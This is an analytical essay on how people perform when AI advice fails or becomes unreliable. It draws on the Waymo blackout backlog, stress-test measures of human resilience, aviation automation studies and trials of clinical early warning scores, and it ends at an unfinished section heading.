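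Hospitals already collect some of the data needed to predict overload. Womack (2018), in *Recognition of Hospital Work System Strain Through Knowledge Elicitation*, asked nurses what they recognise as signs of strain, then looked for traces of it in records of attendance, medication dispensing, staff calls and patients' call buttons. Ten hours into a twelve-hour shift in an intensive-care unit, a model built on these records predicted with 61.3 per cent accuracy whether there would be unplanned overtime, rising to 63.5 per cent with data from the whole shift. That is too inaccurate to manage a ward by, and overtime is only an indirect measure of strain. Still, the result suggests that such records contain some signal, and a hospital could combine them with direct measures such as the age of the oldest unanswered request.

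### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Videos showed driverless Waymo cars stopping at dead signals with hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of the junction.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage. But the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

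The company had introduced these checks early on, when it ran fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time both the fleet and the blackout were larger, outside the range in which the checks had been shown to work.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that it detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm it began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests began to exceed the usual volume markedly at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service less than an hour later, at 5:55 pm.

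But firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo in the way and had to spend time moving it, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the same regulator.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops in which a car stood for two minutes or more and counted as unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total overstates how many cars were waiting at dark signals. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle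 driving in South of Market*, a county transport authority's summary of a hearing in March 2026, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but appears to confuse stops with cars.

A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm. Waymo had stopped offering rides by then, but the cars already on the street still had to be cleared.

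The simple queue assumes that cars need help independently of one another. A blackout breaks that assumption because a single event causes many cars to make the same request at the same kind of junction. If the operator in the earlier example, with five-minute requests, receives an average of 6 an hour and they arrive independently, the mean time to resolution is 10 minutes. If they arrive in groups of six, with one group an hour on average at random moments, it is 35 minutes. The operator's utilisation is 50 per cent in both cases, so a manager who watched only the hourly average would see no difference.

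A large team handles independent requests much better than a small team that is equally busy, but this can make a surge from a common cause more of a surprise. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Waymo does not say how long an answer takes, so suppose it takes one minute. With 63 requests a minute, the agents would be busy 90 per cent of the time, but a car would wait less than three seconds on average, so delays would give little warning that the limit was close. Now suppose that 829 cars in a blackout each asked for a confirmation every ten minutes. They would send 83 requests a minute, and the backlog would grow by 13 a minute even without requests from other cities. This is only an illustration, since the 829 cars were not necessarily all on the road at once and the staffing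 figure dates from two months after the outage.

Some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so someone may have had to free particular cars first. That could be difficult if the remote system treats every car as a separate case. A surge can therefore increase the time each request takes as well as the number of requests.

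Overload is the most likely explanation for the delays, since Waymo blames the backlog, but outsiders can't check how much of the delay it accounts for. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. A car with a poor connection could wait just as long even if agents were free. To separate the two causes, an analyst would need the number of requests per minute, the number of agents on duty and the time per answer, none of which Waymo has published for that day. For Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the senator's staff asked seven companies how often remote workers step in, and all refused to say. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a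 need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operation.

Waymo has mainly tried to lower the arrival rate of requests. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly rise, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. This makes sense because a company can update a fleet's software faster than it can find and train more agents. However, cars then make more decisions without a human check during a blackout, when the streets are most chaotic.

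A fix for dark signals doesn't cover other events that can stop many cars at once. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that heavy traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymos in San Francisco's Presidio, and that some ran out of power. In November, flooded streets stopped several more, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stranded cars don't prove that requests for help backed up, but in both cases a single outside event stopped many cars together. When more storms approached the following week, Waymo suspended all service in the city before they arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The company lost fares during the pause, but it no longer had to predict how many cars would need help at once.

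## Stress tests that lower AI reliability and track decline and recovery

Waymo learned how its confirmation checks behave in a citywide blackout only when one happened. In a stress test, testers look for such failures beforehand by deliberately making conditions worse. In the tests covered here, they lower the quality of the AI's advice, then measure how far performance falls and whether it recovers.

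Most trials instead use a representative sample of ordinary shifts. Their average result estimates what will happen on an average shift, but they include few rare failures. If the ward's AI score goes badly wrong on one shift in a thousand, a trial of 200 ordinary shifts has an 82 per cent chance of including no such shift. In a stress test, the testers decide when the score goes wrong and keep measuring long enough to see whether the nurse adapts, but the result no longer describes an average shift.

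### Measuring loss and recovery

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a method called the Resilience Stress Test for people who make decisions with AI advice. The tester picks the performance to protect, such as the share of deteriorating patients caught, and measures it before the AI gets worse. This is the baseline. After the AI gets worse, the tester divides the time that follows into equal windows and calculates for each one:

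Relative performance = performance in the window / baseline performance

Three figures summarise the response:

- The *deepest loss* is 1 minus the lowest relative performance.
- The *average accumulated loss* is the mean shortfall below 1 across all the windows. Windows above the baseline count as zero. Subtracting this average from 1 gives the share of performance preserved.
- The *recovery time* is how long performance takes to return to a chosen fraction of the baseline, such as 90 per cent, and stay there.

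Suppose a nurse catches 90 per cent of deteriorating patients before the score starts to fail. (The ward figures in this section are invented.)

| Window after the score starts to fail | Patients caught | Relative performance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second | 54% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 72% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 81% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Perhaps the first few wrong scores concerned patients who were obviously ill, so her performance did not drop at first. Her largest loss was 0.4. The shortfalls added up to 0.7, an average of 0.175 over four windows, so she preserved 0.825 of her baseline performance. She reached 90 per cent of the baseline in the fourth window, but a longer test would be needed to show that the recovery lasts.

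A nurse who stayed at 0.825 in every window would have the same preserved share as the first nurse but less than half her deepest loss, so a tester needs both figures. The preserved share also depends on the length of the test. Four more windows at full performance would raise the first nurse's share to 0.91, even though her decline would be just as severe. Liu therefore wants testers to report the task, the baseline, the change in the AI and the observation period with every result.

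When an AI gives mostly good advice and only occasionally bad advice, there is no period of decline to track. Liu has three other measures for this, all calculated only from cases in which the AI was wrong: the person's accuracy before seeing the advice, their accuracy afterwards, and the difference between the two. Accuracy afterwards is the same quantity as W in the formula for right and wrong advice.

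Suppose the score is wrong about 20 patients. If the nurse is right about 14 of them before she sees the score and 9 afterwards, her accuracy falls from 70 to 45 per cent. If she is right about 9 both times, her final accuracy is just as low, but the patients were hard to judge and the score did no net harm.

### Trying the measures on five earlier experiments

Liu applied these measures to public data from five experiments with 1,074 participants. Only one experiment, in which 100 people each made 30 chess decisions, tracked a change in AI quality over time. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent after the twentieth decision.

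Players in this group chose well 69.6 per cent of the time in the ten decisions before the change. The rate fell to 20.8 per cent in the next five decisions and recovered to 32.8 per cent in the last five. The deepest loss was 0.70, and the group preserved 0.385 of its baseline. Players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no similar drop, so harder chess positions do not explain the loss.

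Someone who copied every recommendation would have dropped from about 80 per cent to about 20, a quarter of the baseline. The players did somewhat better, mostly because they grew warier towards the end. Some loss was unavoidable, since even a player who spotted the change at once would have lost the AI's help. Of the 48 players whose baseline was high enough for an individual calculation, about four were back to 90 per cent of that baseline by the last five decisions. Ten decisions are too few to show whether the rest would have recovered.

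Using all 20 earlier decisions as the baseline, instead of the last ten, raises the preserved share from 0.385 to 0.443. The experiment also tested only one size of drop in AI accuracy, so it can't show how the loss varies with the size of the drop. A fall to 50 per cent might have done less damage, or players might have taken longer to notice it.

Three of the other experiments mixed misleading advice into a series of decisions. The table gives average accuracy when the AI was wrong.

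| | Before the advice | After the advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements about art (244 people) | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 points |
| Dermatology (223 people) | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 points |
| Trip planning (258 people) | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 points |

The dermatology participants averaged 15.5 years' experience in the field. Their smaller loss might reflect that experience, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether experience was the cause.

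Trip planning shows why the first column matters. Accuracy after bad advice ranged from 21 to 72 per cent across six versions of the task and varied strongly with the complexity of the trip. But people were already doing badly on the complex trips before they saw any advice. Once Liu accounted for this, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.119), though there could still be a smaller effect. A tester who recorded only final answers would miss the earlier difficulty and conclude that complexity makes people vulnerable to bad advice.

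In the last experiment, 249 people solved logic problems, and some of them took a tutorial meant to help them judge their own performance. Among those who had judged themselves badly, the tutorial cut the average error in self-assessment from 1.67 to 1.14. It had little estimated effect on their accuracy when the AI was wrong. The estimate was a loss of 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. A hospital shouldn't assume that nurses who judge their own limits better will also be better at resisting a failing score.

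Liu inspected all these data while developing the method, so the results aren't an independent test of it. They show that the measures are workable and pick up differences that final accuracy would hide, but none of the results predicts performance at an untested level of AI accuracy.

### Why ignoring the AI scores well

A nurse who never looks at the score performs no worse when it fails, so she gets a perfect result on this kind of test. Suppose three nurses would each judge 70 per cent of patients correctly without the score, and the score's accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent. One nurse ignores the score, one copies it, and one uses it selectively, judging 95 per cent of patients correctly when the score is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong.

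| | Before the fall | After the fall | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Copies the score | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Uses it selectively | 91.5% | 77.5% | 0.85 |

The selective nurse outperforms the nurse who ignores the score, both before and after the fall in reliability, but her preserved share is lower. She was benefiting more from the score, so she lost more when it became less reliable. A hospital that chose displays or trained staff based on preserved share alone would discourage people from using its AI.

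Liu found this trade-off in the art experiment. People who did better on the five cases with misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42). The link was stronger for those who lost the least accuracy to bad advice (−0.61). The link was weaker in dermatology, but caution had a drawback there too. When dermatology participants started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for art. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they accepted the correction 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for art.

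Liu therefore recommends reporting both how much people gain from correct advice and how much they preserve under bad advice. Testers should also publish the plain percentages, because the table above would be misleading without its first two columns.

### Staged failures in aviation

Aviation researchers staged failures of computer advice decades ago. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a tool for rerouting aircraft in flight. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel and timing. Another ten could also ask for the shortest route within limits on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

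The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, which was a known weakness. In the third of four cases, the route it suggested automatically ran between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. One of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, as did three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who received one automatically. The gap between one and four is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce one at least that large about three times in ten.

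The pilots' actions and comments as they worked are more informative. Nine of the ten who received the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots. Several generated a safer western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then chose the computer's route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Anyone predicting performance from how often pilots explored alternatives would have expected this group to do best.

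The computer's suggestions helped on an easier case. Of the 20 pilots who had them, 19 took the better northern route, while four of the ten sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe the same mix of benefit and harm in a 1997 paper by the flight-planning team, where the tool improved average performance but made some users perform worse when it was brittle.

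Experiments like this can stage only a few surprises, and pilots' time is expensive. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues therefore tried to predict by computer how often pilots would fail to notice an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway (*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, 2009). They first pooled 25 flight-simulator studies, in which pilots missed 32 per cent of such events.

Pilots missed 50 per cent of unexpected events outside the window when these were the first in the experiment, but only 23 per cent when something had already gone wrong. Part of this gap may come from the equipment, because many of the studies of first events used a display that shows the flight path as a tunnel and draws the pilot's eyes down into the cockpit. For events inside the cockpit, the miss rate was 41 per cent either way.

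Their model, N-SEEV, simulates where a pilot looks. The simulated eye tends to move towards things that stand out, places where a pilot would expect change, and information that matters to the task, and it avoids long movements. It settles on two places a second, and if it doesn't reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts a miss. Wickens and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times for each of six conditions. Every predicted miss rate was within 14 percentage points of the pooled result, and four were within seven.

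That fit is respectable but rests on only six data points. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.73, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. The model also underestimated the effect of surprise, predicting a gap of about 10 points between first and later events outside the window when the actual gap was 27. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the tunnel display may be partly responsible, and that a first failure may also differ in kind from later ones. If first failures do differ in kind, a forecast based on how people handle failures they half expect will be too optimistic about the first one that surprises them.

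They then used the model to predict performance under procedures planned for future air traffic. It predicted that pilots watching a traffic display to keep their own distance from other aircraft would miss 52 per cent of surprising events outside the window, rising to 83 per cent if an engine also failed. These are extrapolations for a pilot flying alone and are most useful for choosing which procedures to try first in a simulator with real pilots.

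### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In the flight-planning study, people chose the bad route most often when the computer did the most work. Many researchers expect this pattern generally. As automation takes over more of a task, people should perform better while it works and worse when it fails. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. On a hospital ward, software that highlights abnormal readings has a lower degree of automation than software that also calculates a risk, and software that chooses the treatment has the highest degree.

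Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation went with better routine performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments, and with worse performance after a breakdown, at −0.34 across nine. The second correlation strengthened to −0.90 when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, but that figure comes from only two experiments. Rank correlations measure only how consistently one thing rises or falls with another, so a hospital couldn't use them to work out how many more patients its nurses would miss.

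In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures with different degrees of computer support. More automation did not worsen their performance during failures, and their *situation awareness* (their grasp of what was going on) improved. In a separate paper, Jamieson and Skraaning note that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included participants who weren't students.

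In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the computer support never failed; the failure was a plant valve that didn't close. This is like testing whether nurses can spot a patient's collapse while the AI score is working, when the lumberjack effect concerns what happens if the score is wrong. They also object to the measure of awareness, which asked crews how important various readings were. A nurse can know that oxygen matters without knowing that this patient's oxygen is falling. The study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, and the crews' own ratings of how the automation affected them agreed with the lumberjack effect.

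The objection about the valve is persuasive. The nuclear study shows that professionals can handle a plant failure well with highly automated support that works, but it provides little evidence about how they handle support that gives wrong instructions. Still, this doesn't make the student experiments a good guide to professionals. For an experienced nurse, the lumberjack effect is a reason to test the more automated design harder, but it can't be used to estimate how much performance would drop.

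Researchers still disagree about what should count as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow ones. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that experimental data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because its behaviour emerges from too many interactions. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, adds that the classic effects come from trained operators in bounded tasks, so it is an open question whether they hold for the untrained public using generative AI.

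### Designing a test near a suspected breakpoint

Testers first have to decide how the AI will fail, since the cause of its errors affects how many of them people catch. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) offer a checklist in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. It covers, among other things, whether an AI's errors follow a pattern, whether a small change in the input can flip its output, and how it performs near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. In their example of an AI that suggests landing orders to air traffic controllers, the suggestion might keep changing, or controllers might not understand it in time, and a scale of accuracy would capture neither failure.

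Once testers have a scale, they should concentrate on the levels where they expect people's behaviour to change. Suppose a small study finds that nurses still follow the score when it is 80 per cent accurate but have mostly stopped at 60 per cent. The breakpoint is probably between the two, so the next level to test is 70, followed by 65 or 75 depending on the result. Another test at 95 per cent would add little. One much lower level is still worth testing, in case there is a second breakpoint.

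Short sessions limit how precisely a study can locate the breakpoint. Over 20 patients, a score with 75 per cent accuracy is wrong for five and one with 70 per cent accuracy is wrong for six, a difference nurses could hardly notice, let alone respond to.

Keeping the failure unexpected is harder. Testers can place it after a long reliable stretch, vary its timing and avoid announcing it, but each person can experience a first failure only once. If the same 20 nurses go through five levels of AI accuracy, they will be caught off guard at the first level but expect trouble at the other four. Testers therefore need different nurses for each level. They can follow each group afterwards to measure recovery, because recovery is a response to a failure the nurses have already experienced.

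This quickly requires many participants. With one event per person, testers would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between pilots' first and later surprises (50 and 23 per cent missed). Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, note that tests of most systems might at best get tens of participants in total. A hospital with 60 volunteers could test one level fairly well or compare two levels poorly.

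Simulators protect patients, but they change the behaviour under test. A nurse on a real ward may have seen six months of accurate scores before the first serious failure, while Liu's chess players had seen 20 decisions. Volunteers also know they are in an experiment and may watch for tricks. Both differences probably make the simulated loss smaller than the real one. But a nurse in a simulator may have no colleague to ask and less reason to try hard, which would make the loss larger. Testers can't tell from the simulator alone which effect is stronger.

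Computer models could replace scarce volunteers, but Helmer and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet do this in a validated way for human-machine teams. N-SEEV models only whether a pilot notices an event, not how the pilot works out what it means and what to do. Helmer and colleagues also warn that many systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers seldom check whether people can.

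DARPA's *EDGE* (Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility), a completed programme of the US military's research agency, aimed to make such testing part of ordinary design work. It sought fast, repeatable tools for creating and testing interfaces that help operators adapt to situations outside normal operation. It focused on measuring and supporting operators' situation awareness, which DARPA did not want designers to sacrifice to reduce mental effort. But as the nuclear dispute shows, a measure of awareness depends heavily on what the testers ask. When an interface scores well on such a measure, testers still need to stage a failure to see how much performance its users preserve.

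## Clinical monitoring: what tests with nurses show

*The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a 2026 review, cites estimates that between 5 and 10 per cent of hospital patients suffer a severe event such as a cardiac arrest or an admission to intensive care. Nurses look for warning signs in breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness. On a general ward they monitor several patients at once, and they miss some of these signs. The review also cites UK data in which failures to recognise or respond to deterioration caused 23 per cent of the severe events that ended in sudden death.

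An early warning score turns a patient's vital signs into points and adds them up. AI versions also use laboratory results and nurses' records. The standard scores sort patients fairly well. Given one patient who will die and one who won't, they typically rank the first as higher-risk 70 to 80 per cent of the time, according to *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*. But the overview found only limited and inconsistent evidence that using the scores improves patient outcomes.

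A good score can make no difference to patients' outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert died, compared with 1.2 per cent of the rest, but telling a nurse about the alert changed neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care.

The extensibility plots that Morey, Rayo and their colleagues presented in 2020 use joint results instead of the machine's accuracy alone. They need only two numbers from each case: how challenging it was and how well the people and the machine performed together.

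### The 2025 experiment

Morey, Rayo and Woods later ran a much larger test, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The laboratory's projects had mostly involved 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

Participants imagined they were monitoring patients remotely and rated their concern about each of the ten intensive-care patients. The screen always showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. Three of the four conditions added an AI prediction, annotations or both.

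Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading, according to an article in AI Frontiers.

The percentages describe how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies, compared with how well they did so without AI. They aren't shares of patients judged correctly, so a loss can exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that without AI, participants give emergencies an average concern of 7 and non-emergencies an average of 3, a gap of 4 points. The table uses invented ratings to show how this gap could change.

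| | Emergencies | Non-emergencies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% better | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| 100% worse | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 120% worse | 4.6 | 5.4 | −0.8 |

At 100 per cent worse, the ratings no longer separate the two groups. Beyond that, participants worry more about the patients who are fine. With the most misleading predictions, the ratings ranged from barely separating the groups to slightly reversing their order. These ratings are averages, so some participants may still have ranked the patients correctly. The percentages also depend on the gap between the groups' ratings without AI. If that gap were only 2 points, losing 4 points would count as 200 per cent worse, so it is risky to compare these figures with those from another task.

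In breast screening, the cancers that the tool missed tended to be hard for readers too, but here the AI struggled with some routine cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Participants shown a misleading prediction on one of these cases consistently took emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse. An analyst who had tested the nurses and the AI separately would probably have predicted that the team would perform well, because their errors fell on different patients and each could in principle have covered for the other.

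Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. They did not protect participants from bad predictions, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says its effect "roundly overwhelmed" that of the annotations. Annotations alone helped less than predictions did when the AI was right, and did less harm when it was wrong. A hospital that expects its AI to fail more often in a surge might prefer annotations alone, though it would give up some benefit on ordinary days.

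The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the AI changed how people thought about the patients, and that neither laziness nor a conscious decision to defer to the AI explains the losses. If so, telling nurses to try harder or stay sceptical may not help much. The first of the research laboratory's preliminary design principles is that a machine should show people how its model of the world may be wrong, even when it hasn't detected a mismatch between the two. For a ward score, this could mean displaying which of the patient's lab results were missing when the software calculated it.

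### How far the ten cases reach

The experiment is most useful for predicting what happens as AI advice gets worse. The AI predictions it tested varied so widely in quality that a hospital can estimate the effect of a poor prediction by interpolating between two observed cases instead of extrapolating beyond the data.

A rough calculation shows that a ward could benefit greatly from its AI on average while its nurses' judgement collapsed for one patient in twenty. The middle of each range is a gain of 60 per cent from the most correct predictions and a loss of 108 per cent from the most misleading. If 5 per cent of a ward's predictions were of the misleading kind and the rest were of the correct kind, nurses would separate emergencies from non-emergencies about 52 per cent better on average than without AI. The average effect would stay positive until about 36 per cent of the predictions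 were misleading. The calculation assumes that both kinds of case have the same mix of emergencies and are equally easy without AI, which is unlikely to hold exactly.

The experiment didn't vary workload. Participants assessed cases one at a time, and none of the four conditions added patients or reduced the time to decide. Participants also worked from a screen, where they couldn't visit the patient or ask a colleague and didn't have to persuade a doctor. The results don't show whether a nurse with fourteen patients would follow a misleading prediction more often than one with four. She might, because she has no time to look at the chart. But participants may already have followed the prediction so closely with one patient at a time that time pressure could add little.

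The sample is also unusual because only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, far too few to establish how licensed nurses respond. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, and the researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. That is a reason not to assume that experienced nurses would be safe, but it doesn't show how they would perform.

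The study also used only ten cases, each with its own prediction, so the misleading predictions were all about a few particular patients. Comparing each case with and without AI accounts for differences in how hard the cases were to begin with, but it doesn't show that an equally misleading prediction would have harmed nurses' judgement of a different patient as much.

### Two field studies in which fewer patients died

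Hospitals have also tried AI scores on real wards, with much better results than the worst cases in the experiment. The strongest evidence is a randomised trial of CONCERN, an early warning system that uses data on how nurses monitor their patients. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

A worried nurse may check vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires it every six, or hold back a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is slower than usual. *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) describes how developers found a strong signal in the mere fact that some measurements were taken, such as a white blood cell count at two in the morning. Every hour, their software turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red mark in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in.

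Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show this mark or carry on as usual. The units were in four hospitals across two health systems in the north-eastern United States, and the trial ran for a year in each system.

| | With CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
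| Hospital stays analysed | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the risk of death was 36 per cent lower with CONCERN (interval 22 to 47 per cent). According to NEJM Journal Watch, that is one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25 per cent higher, probably because staff acted earlier.

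The deaths in the table are only those that were the patient's first recorded event, so someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer. Because CONCERN increased transfers, this rule could make it look better than it was, but it can't account for the whole fall in deaths. Transfers rose by about 0.18 percentage points and deaths fell by 0.40, so even if every additional transferred patient had later died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain.

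The second study looked at the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into Epic's widely used patient-record software. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team of critical-care staff when a patient enters the highest-risk category. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) introduced the index across 11 hospitals, and researchers compared outcomes for 23,132 high-risk patients before and after. Mortality fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent. The share of stays in which staff called the response team rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

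This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other things may have changed between the two periods. The patients' risk evidently changed, because the fall in the odds of death shrank from the 24 per cent implied by the raw figures to 18 per cent when the researchers adjusted for risk.

The study also can't isolate the AI's effect, because staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the response team all came at the same time. The researchers think the combination probably produced the benefit. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, O'Mahony, a senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself. This is both a weakness and an advantage for predicting joint performance, since the study measured the whole system that patients depend on. It also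 means a hospital that buys only the software can't expect the same result.

Neither study contradicts the nurse experiment. Both measured the average result of using a score whose advice was presumably good for most patients, whereas the experiment separately tested what happens when the advice is bad.

### Why these averages do not locate a breakpoint

Rossetti and colleagues point out that CONCERN improved outcomes even though their trial took place between 2020 and 2022, when poor staffing and sicker patients were common. This is reasonable evidence that the benefit doesn't require ideal conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether the benefit holds on the worst shifts.

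Suppose that without a score, 100 patients would die, 5 on surge shifts and 95 on other shifts. A score that cuts deaths by 40 per cent on other shifts but raises them by 40 per cent on surge shifts would leave 57 + 7 = 64 deaths. The overall reduction is 36 per cent, the same as in the trial. A score that cut deaths by 36 per cent on every shift would also leave 64 deaths.

These two scores would have been hard to tell apart in the trial even if its results had been sorted by staffing. Five per cent of the 265 deaths under usual care is about 13, too few to distinguish a 40 per cent rise from no change. Rossetti and colleagues compared units with and without CONCERN, not busy shifts with quiet ones. The supplement to the published trial, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), marks the checklist item on methods for subgroup and other additional analyses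 as not applicable.

CONCERN may become less accurate in a surge because its main input is the extra attention that nurses give to patients who worry them. A nurse with fourteen patients may be worried about one of them but not have time for an additional check. The software then has less data, and the mark may stay green. Because the workload would reduce both the nurse's attention and the AI's accuracy, an analyst who treated workload and AI error as independent would underestimate the loss.

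Nobody has shown that this happens, and there is some evidence against a large effect. The original protocol allowed for a new version of the model every three months in case nurses changed how they kept records. An interim analysis at the first health system found no need for one, so the same version ran throughout, including during the pandemic. The software also sends an email warning when the volume of incoming data differs from past levels. But the interim analysis measured the model's overall performance, so one bad week on one ward could easily have gone unnoticed.

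Hospitals can also run out of capacity to respond to alerts. CONCERN led to more transfers to intensive care, which help only while beds are available. In a review of the trial for clinicians, Peter Liu advises hospitals to increase their intensive-care capacity before introducing such a system. In the Epic study, the share of high-risk stays with a response-team call rose by almost half. If a team had been spending 60 per cent of its time on such calls, an increase of that size would raise the figure to nearly 90 per cent, and queues lengthen quickly at that level. The hospital would see only the lives saved on ordinary days, but the team would have much less spare capacity in a surge than it had before the AI was introduced.

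To find a breakpoint in field data, researchers would have to estimate the benefit at different workloads. An earlier study of the Epic index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, estimated the effect of alerts at one level of patient risk by comparing patients just above the score at which alerts began with patients just below it. To study workload instead, a hospital could record the number of patients per nurse on every shift and compare wards with and without the score at each level. It would still have few surges to learn from, and the nurses on those shifts would often differ from the usual ones because hospitals fill gaps with temporary staff.

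### A simulated emergency with a chatbot

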